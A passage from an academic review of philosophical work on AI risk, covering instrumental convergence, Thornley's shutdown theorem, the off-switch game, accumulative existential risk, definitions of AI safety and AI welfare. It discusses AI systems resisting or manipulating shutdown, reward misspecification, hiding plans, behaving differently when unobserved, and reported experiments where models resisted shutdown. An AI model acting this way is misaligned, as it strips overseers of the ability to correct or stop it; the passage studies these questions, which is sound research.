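Finally, Sia tends to choose acts that leave her more choices later. If she can take one prize today or wait and choose from nine others, there is only a one in ten chance that today's prize is her favourite, so she will probably wait.

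Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, greater intelligence, technology or resources. He argues that a preference for more choices need not favour survival, using a game in which Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which gives her the same choice again if she lives. Sia will probably play. The example shows that an agent can seek more choices at the risk of its survival, but the case is unusual, because an agent ordinarily has to stay on to have any choices.

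Alexander Turner and colleagues published a relevant theorem in 2021. Roughly, if one state gives an agent access to everything that another does, apart from relabelling, and to more, then most ways of assigning rewards favour the first. An agent that has been shut down can reach no other state, so most rewards favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replies by replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most rewards favour going there. Either engineers can solve the problem by building a Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same. In the second case, we can infer little about what an agent will do from the number of states it can reach.

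Gallow's third condition has a similar weakness, since anyone who cares about paperclips will give similar scores to worlds with similar numbers of paperclips. In an online discussion of his draft, Gallow asked critics to say which probability distribution he should use instead. That is a fair request, because Bostrom's argument is supposed to work without assumptions about the machine's goals. Gallow also proves that, when Sia has *n* options, she has at least a 1 in 2^(*n*−1) chance of choosing any particular one. If one of four options is catastrophic, the risk is at least 12.5 per cent. His model undermines the claim that nearly any goal leads to a grab for resources, but randomly chosen goals would still be dangerous without that bias.

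### Promoting a goal

Nathaniel Sharadin objects that an act promotes a goal only in comparison with some alternative. On the most common view, an act promotes a goal by making success more likely, and Sharadin argues that this must mean more likely than a particular alternative act would make it. Gathering vast resources rather than none would help almost any agent, but that is worrying only if those are the only two options. A reason to gather vast resources rather than moderate ones would be worrying much more often, but many goals provide no such reason. Someone who wants a stick of gum, for example, is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

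On a rival view, an act promotes a goal by making the world more like one in which the goal is achieved. This doesn't help Bostrom either, because getting richer doesn't make a person's world any more like one in which they have bought the gum.

Bostrom's examples are open-ended goals, such as calculating the digits of pi, for which more resources always seem better. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most goals are like this. That is a good answer to a claim about all possible goals, but companies may well choose open-ended goals for their systems, such as higher profits. Sharadin adds that having vast resources is different from pursuing them, since the pursuit is difficult and can fail disastrously, but this objection is weaker for more capable machines.

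### Expected utility and exploitation

Gallow assumes that Sia maximises expected utility. According to a well-known argument, any advanced AI would do so, because others could exploit it if it didn't. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for the apple. It ends up with the apple again, but three pence poorer. According to the argument, a competent AI would avoid such losses and would therefore obey the axioms of expected utility theory.

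Adam Bales rejects this argument in the AI safety issue. One of the axioms, continuity, implies that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the risk of C is small enough. Nobody has shown that violating continuity leads to a certain loss. Bales also doubts that complete protection from exploitation would be worth the computing power and training effort. Companies use boards that decide by majority vote, even though such boards can end up with circular preferences.

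Even if the argument worked, we could predict very little from it, because any behaviour maximises expected utility for an agent whose goal is to behave exactly that way. Bales accepts that competitive pressure may make AI systems conform more closely to expected utility theory. But predicting what a system will do requires knowing something about its goals. Gallow and Sharadin reach much the same conclusion.

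### The timing objection

Southan, Ward and Semler dispute goal preservation, the part of the thesis that Gallow found most plausible. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they argue that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it never fails to take the means to a goal it has. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes achieving it more likely, but deny that giving it up is irrational.

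When Southan posted *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* on the web forum LessWrong, a reader replied that the AI systems to fear are those that want things the way Gandhi wanted to avoid murder. Someone like Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him enjoy killing, because he judges the future by what he cares about now. Another reply was that people will probably build such systems, since humans are roughly like this and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that are different.

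The timing objection refutes the claim that rationality alone requires goal preservation, but it gives little reason to expect that actual systems would let people change their goals.

### The case for expecting dangerous goals

Carlsmith argues that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, and that people will have strong incentives to do so. On his account, safe agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people, and the problem will grow until humanity loses control permanently. His argument requires only some systems to seek power, not almost every possible agent, so results about randomly chosen goals weaken it less than they weaken Bostrom's.

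Defenders give two main reasons to expect dangerous goals. One is that designers reward the wrong thing. A simulated gardener, rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so it can test drugs on them.

The other reason is that a goal that works in training can generalise badly. An agent that had learned to open chests with keys treated collecting keys as a goal in itself, so where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

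Thorstad agrees that such errors will happen but doubts they will be large enough to cause catastrophe. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. A catastrophic system would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value something else so highly that it outweighed everything. He also notes that the worst examples involve very simple systems, while language models understand what people mean. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up a cure, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

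The defenders' best reply is that a system can understand human values without caring about them. A system whose goal was power would also have given the right answer, and Thorstad himself writes that such a system would gain nothing by revealing its plans. GPT-4o's answer does make Russell's literal-minded machine less likely, because a system that understands an instruction need not follow it to absurd lengths. But the answer is weak evidence about a much more capable system's goals.

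### Thornley's shutdown theorem

If a few systems might seek power, people will want to be able to switch them off. The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Nate Soares and colleagues posed a broader form of the problem in 2015. In his paper in the AI safety issue, Elliott Thornley proves that these requirements are hard to meet together, though each is easy to meet on its own.

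In his first theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, prevent its pressing (or at least make it less likely), or press it. Suppose that running on is worth 10 to the agent and shutdown is worth 2. If it leaves the button alone, the chance of shutdown is 0.5, and if it interferes, the chance falls to 0.1. The expected utilities are:

leave: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6

prevent: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2

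So the agent interferes, and would do so even if interfering reduced its payoff by up to 3.2. If shutdown were worth 10 and continuing to run were worth 2, the agent would press the shutdown button itself.

The theorem is more general than this example, because it doesn't require the agent to maximise expected utility. Most of Bales's objections therefore do not affect it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists its six conditions:

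1. The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
2. Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
3. It prefers a higher chance of the better of two prospects.
4. Moving probability between prospects that it likes equally makes no difference to it.
5. It plans by backward induction, working out what it would choose later and treating that as fixed when it chooses now.
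6. It doesn't mind tampering with the button as such, and cares only about the results.

Under these conditions, an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, and will reliably press the button if it prefers what it expects to happen afterward. The theorem does not cover an agent that has no preference either way, and Thornley's proposed solution relies on this gap.

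He also proves that the more patient an agent is, meaning the more it cares about the future, the more it will give up now to control the shutdown button. Suppose a machine earns 1 unit a day while it runs and nothing after shutdown, and that interfering with the button raises its chance of staying on from 0.5 to 0.9. If each day counts half as much as the day before, staying on is worth 2 units in total, and the machine would give up at most 0.8 units to interfere. If each day counts 99 per cent as much, staying on is worth 100 units, and it would give up as many as 40. Designers could make machines safer by making them impatient, but an impatient machine would be useless for any long project.

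### An AI that wants to be off

Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose building AI systems whose only final goal is their own shutdown. The developers would keep a shutdown button out of the system's reach and press it once the system had done something useful. Such a system would not aim to survive or to hoard resources for later. If it became able to escape human control, it would probably shut itself down, which would also warn its developers about its abilities. Goldstein and Robinson deliberately drop Thornley's requirement that the system should not try to get the button pressed.

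Soares and colleagues had already objected that a machine like this would manipulate people into shutting it down, for instance by threatening them or doing enough damage to make them act. Goldstein and Robinson think their proposal can overcome this objection. That depends largely on whether honest work is the machine's easiest way to get shut down. If frightening people is quicker, the machine has a reason to do that, although it would also have a reason to stop as soon as they gave in.

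### The off-switch game

Another approach makes the machine uncertain about what people want. In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues published in 2017, an AI can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person decide whether to stop it. Suppose the AI believes an action has a 0.7 chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 0.3 chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 4, and switching off has a value of 0. Deferring has an expected value of 7, because the person will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad. The AI defers because it expects the person's decision to reveal whether the action is good.

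Sven Neth gives two reasons why an AI might not defer to people. First, it might not value learning. Expected utility maximisers normally welcome free information, but some other theories of rational choice allow an agent to refuse it, and Bales has shown that advanced AI need not follow expected utility theory. Second, even an AI that values learning might not be certain that it will learn what people really prefer, because people can make mistakes. In the example, if the AI expects the person to decide wrongly more than 30 per cent of the time, deferring is worth less than 4, so it will act without asking. This is a serious problem, because a machine much more capable than people could have good reason to think they often make mistakes.

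*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of a game in which an AI assists a person whose preferences it has to learn. The paper argues that a safe system needs uncertainty, preferences that leave some options unranked, and a scale of value on which some considerations outweigh any amount of others.

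### Thorstad on shutdown

Thorstad thinks Thornley's theorem describes the wrong situation. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but drops it when he asks. The dog's preference depends on whether he has asked, and an AI's could too. A request to shut down is also evidence that something has gone wrong. In the worked case, suppose the request convinces the agent that continuing to run has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe worth −100. Continuing is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. Shutdown is worth 2, so the agent prefers to shut down.

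This works only if the agent regards the catastrophe as bad. Thornley argues that developers will find it hard to build agents that always do what people want. Thorstad replies that an agent could fall well short of that and still care enough to avoid destroying humanity after an urgent warning. The dispute over shutdown therefore depends on the earlier one about how badly an AI's goals could go wrong. Thorstad's answer is convincing if the worst errors are moderate, but an agent that cares nothing for people would treat a shutdown request only as a reason to interfere with the button soon.

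Thorstad also objects that Thornley's solution, training agents to have no preference between a longer and a shorter run, sacrifices performance. In simple simulated worlds, Thornley and colleagues have trained agents that collect as many coins as they can in whatever time they have, but choose at random whether to press a button that gives them more time. An ordinary agent presses it whenever there are more coins to gain, so Thornley's agents collect fewer on average. Thorstad shows that this loss can be arbitrarily large if the extra time is valuable enough. But Thornley wants to avoid agents that would do anything for more time, so some loss is unavoidable. Whether it is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown in dangerous ways.

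Experiments have found that some leading AI models resist shutdown, although clearer instructions greatly reduce or eliminate this resistance. As Thorstad points out, the most thorough of these studies did not use a task in which continuing to run would cause serious harm, so it is better evidence that models can resist shutdown than that they would do so in a catastrophe.

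## What counts as existential risk, AI safety and alignment

Contributors to the journal's AI safety issue disagree about what an existential catastrophe from AI would look like, which research counts as preventing harm, and whether some of that research makes things worse. The standard argument ends in a single disaster, in which a superintelligent machine overpowers the people who built it, but much of the issue does not start from that scenario.

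### Decisive and accumulative risk

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks of an existential catastrophe as a "single decisive event" in which humanity fails. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) applies this idea to AI and calls it the decisive hypothesis, on which an abrupt, large-scale event, usually caused by a superintelligence, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that smaller harms from many AI systems build up and interact, weakening society's ability to recover until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

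Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario for 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent of people control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Governments watch their citizens constantly, small laboratories use AI to design pathogens, and hackers use household devices to attack power grids. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people who no longer trust any source of information cannot work together to restore order. Faults in the AI systems that run hospitals and communications add to the chaos, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

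This scenario needs none of the four steps of the standard argument. It does not require superintelligence, so Thorstad's doubts about rapid growth do not affect it. It does not require orthogonality or instrumental convergence, because criminals, governments and companies supply the bad motives. No machine has to resist shutdown either, because there are many systems and switching them all off would cut off services that people rely on. However, Kasirzadeh has to assume that the harms reinforce one another faster than institutions can repair them, and that the final collapse is permanent.

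Kasirzadeh's argument is weakest where it assumes that a collapse would be permanent. She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected. Her example is COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection explains why a collapse would spread, but not why it would last, and the world economy recovered from COVID-19 within a few years. A global collapse would be harder to recover from, because no untouched neighbour could help with rebuilding. But even if it killed an enormous number of people, it might leave survivors who could start again, as Thorstad argues about nuclear war.

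The surveillance in the scenario is a more plausible cause of permanent loss. A government that could detect and suppress all opposition might last indefinitely, without any collapse. But Kasirzadeh treats surveillance mainly as something that weakens society before the crash. She also allows for a weaker reading, on which the accumulated risk is catastrophic but not existential, and her scenario supports only that reading.

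Another objection is that nobody could predict how so many small harms would combine. Kasirzadeh considers this complexity a strength because she thinks it reflects how AI affects the world better than the paperclip-maximizer thought experiment does. She recommends using computer simulations and looking for early warning signs. But she doesn't specify where the dangerous thresholds lie, and until someone finds them, almost any series of harmful events will be consistent with the hypothesis.

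The distinction is still useful for policy even if the accumulated harms would be very bad but not existential, because a government that prepared only for a sudden takeover could miss them. Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI to prevent a takeover, on the model of nuclear non-proliferation. She wants many separate bodies to deal with accumulating harms by watching their own sectors and sharing what they find, as financial regulators do.

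### The Safety Conception

Many people in the field sharply separate existential risk from the social harms in Kasirzadeh's scenario. She cites a 2023 CNN interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who had left Google to speak about existential risk, distinguished his concerns from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want to keep that line out of the definition of AI safety. Under what they call the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to the field if and only if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment". They expect that many researchers would agree if asked, but find that in practice the field often uses a narrower definition.

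One habit they criticise is defining the field by future catastrophes. Their examples include a 2021 paper led by Dan Hendrycks, the founder of the Center for AI Safety, that defines safety research in machine learning "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks", which roughly means catastrophic ones. The other habit is treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which identifies hazards in engineered systems, estimates how likely they are and tries to reduce them. This leaves out research that doesn't use engineering methods, such as philosophical work on instrumental convergence or proposals for licensing powerful models.

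Their method is conceptual engineering, in which philosophers ask which concept would be best to have, regardless of what people currently mean by the word. They propose that a good concept of AI safety should explain what the field's central projects have in common and help to reduce harm. The catastrophic definition explains poorly what those projects have in common, because most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models and applies to small harms as much as to large ones. For example, language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what is in their training text.

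If AI safety is defined in terms of future catastrophe, researchers have to justify work on current systems by arguing that the results will carry over to much more powerful ones. In practice, only those who already worry about catastrophe will make that argument, so the definition keeps other people out. It could also let companies advertise their concern for safety while resisting effective regulation.

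If the Safety Conception is right, research on bias, privacy and misinformation is AI safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that it should appear at the same conferences as work on catastrophe, and that AI companies shouldn't have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. The definition is wide, but it excludes research that has some other aim than reducing harm, such as work on whether an AI system's power over people is legitimate, on justice for those it has already harmed, or on new forms of political representation.

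In a field this broad, it may no longer be clear what to work on first. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that catastrophic risks would lose only their automatic priority. Work on these risks should still come first if it prevents more harm than other work, but they suspect that it doesn't.

This reply is fair, but it doesn't show how to set priorities. Suppose a project would cut the chance of human extinction by one in a million. Counting only people now alive, that saves about 8,000 lives in expectation. Counting everyone who might live in the future, it saves vastly more. Whether the project should come before work on biased medical software depends on which count is right and how reliable the one-in-a-million estimate is, and the Safety Conception doesn't settle either question. It also gives little reason to oppose specialisation. Medicine as a whole aims to reduce disease, but that doesn't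 make cancer hospitals arbitrary. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also reject a separate discipline for existential risk, but the case against one is weaker than the case for shared conferences.

### Whether safety work could backfire

Harding and Kirk-Giannini assume that research aimed at reducing harm usually reduces it. Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne question this in *AI safety: a climb to Armageddon?* They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a likely death. Their argument about AI has the same structure:

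1. A safety failure will occur. They suggest counting as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things go worse.

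It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to all safety measures, because sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't make it more dangerous later.

A purely illustrative case, which is not theirs, shows the arithmetic. Suppose that without safety measures a weak system is certain to fail and do 10 units of damage. With them, developers go on to build a stronger system, which has a half chance of failing and doing 100 units. The expected damage is:

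without safety measures: 1 × 10 = 10

with safety measures: 0.5 × 100 = 50

The measures halve the chance of failure but make the expected damage five times as great. They would have to bring the chance below 10 per cent to be worth having. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne make the stronger assumption that failure is certain either way, so on their version the expected damage would be 10 without the measures and 100 with them.

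Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne consider three replies. Optimists reject the first premise because they think safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and his coauthors answer that every safety measure depends on fallible people and equipment, which limits how reliable it can be. They add that safety demands ever greater precision, while almost any careless use of great power does damage. They think using AI to improve safety wouldn't solve this, because even if its power to protect usually kept pace with its power to harm, one bad fluctuation would be enough for disaster.

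Whether failure is certain depends on how the risk changes over time. If human fallibility kept the risk at 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of a failure within a thousand years would be about 63 per cent, and it would keep rising after that. If the risk started at 1 per cent a year and halved every year, the total chance of failure would never reach 2 per cent. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne give good reasons to doubt that the risk could keep halving, but they don't show that failure is certain within any period that matters for decisions now.

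Mitigation means limiting the damage when a failure comes, as a net would for the climber, and it targets the second premise. The reply is that mitigation relies on the same fallible people, and that undoing harm is harder than preventing it. Anyone can make a ripple in a pond by throwing a stone, but smoothing it out takes very fine control. Mitigation may also make the timing of failure more variable, which increases the average damage if damage rises steeply with the time before failure. If damage were the square of the number of years before failure, a failure in year 10 would do 100 units of damage, while a failure equally likely to come in year 5 or year 15 would do 125 on average.

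They concede that fixing handles to the rock might be an excellent idea, because although the handles would help the climber to go higher, she could also grab them as she fell. Many real safety measures may be like the handles. A system that monitors an AI's actions, for instance, can prevent some failures and cut others short.

Holists object to judging safety measures only by the first failure. Some think a serious failure would teach people more than a mild one, and others think the benefits of advanced AI outweigh even a final disaster. A third group imagines a terrorist who will destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. If only the village can be saved, saving it makes the first successful attack larger but is obviously right.

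Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne reply that if chalk is a bad idea for one climb, it is a bad idea for every climb, and that any estimate of AI's long-term benefits is highly speculative. They answer the terrorist example by pointing out that nobody can be sure a final disaster is coming. An early failure might frighten people into preventing a later one, whereas an AI that seemed safe would attract more funding and might make the disaster happen sooner.

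The answer about repeated climbs is the least convincing. A climber who falls has to start again from the ground, but after a small accident AI developers would still have their computers, their methods and most of their funding. If the developers in the illustrative case went on to build the stronger system, with the same half chance of failure, the expected damage would be 10 + 50 = 60 without early safety measures, compared with 50 with them. The argument works only if early failures stop or greatly slow the development of AI. It is therefore a better argument for restricting that development, which Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne mention as a possible consequence, than for abandoning safety work.

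Successful safety research might also backfire. According to an abstract on PhilArchive, Inchul Yum argued in 2024 that if aligning AI becomes easy, terrorists and rogue states will find it easier to build systems that serve their destructive aims.

### What AI should be aligned with

Yum's worry arises if alignment means making a system do whatever its owner wants, and several papers in the AI safety issue reject that goal. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences represent people's values poorly. They propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, such as the role of an assistant, and that the people affected negotiate those standards. Gabriel and Keeling (2025) also rely on a fair process in *A Matter of Principle?*. They argue that telling a system to follow human intentions, or to be helpful,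 honest and harmless, gives it too little guidance when several parties are involved and fails to justify its behaviour to everyone it affects. In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, Millière (2025) describes how attackers exploit conflicts between norms in language models trained to be helpful, honest and harmless, for instance by making a dangerous request look like one that a helpful assistant ought to grant. People can stop and consider which norm matters more, but Millière argues that training gives models only shallow habits, and that the reasoning models available in 2025 had not fixed this. If Millière is right, a clever user could still talk a model out of following its principles, even if a fair process had produced excellent ones.

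### Safety measures and AI welfare

In their paper for the AI safety issue, Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims ask what people might owe to AI systems, whereas all the proposals above concern what AI systems owe to people. If some systems have welfare, meaning that things can go well or badly for them, then ordinary safety measures could wrong them. Developers confine AI systems, watch them, alter their values and switch them off, and doing any of these to a human being would need a strong justification. Standard safety tests also often involve deceiving a model about its situation, as *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) points out. Long, Sebo and Sims conclude that there is a moderately strong tension between protecting people from AI and treating AI well.

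The conclusion requires only a realistic possibility that AI systems have welfare. *AI Welfare Risks*, another paper accepted by *Philosophical Studies*, argues that this possibility is realistic in the near future under all the major theories of well-being. It identifies reinforcement learning and restrictions on a system's behaviour as likely sources of harm. Developers use both to make AI safe, so they could not simply give them up.

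Others think the two aims can support each other. In the expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), one view was that safety and welfare concerns are apt to conflict, while another was that giving AI systems rights to own property and make contracts could both benefit them and help avoid human extinction. Eleos AI's *Research priorities for AI welfare* favours measures that would be useful even if current systems have no welfare, such as ways of communicating and cooperating with them. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* sets consciousness aside and argues that welfare-like states in language models matter for safety in their own right.

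Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition would put both concerns in one field, although they do not discuss this. If training can harm an AI system, that harm comes from AI development, and research to prevent it counts as AI safety research. But the two concerns would still conflict. To test whether a model would misbehave when unobserved, developers usually have to make it believe it is unobserved, and a company that promised never to deceive its models would have to give up that test.
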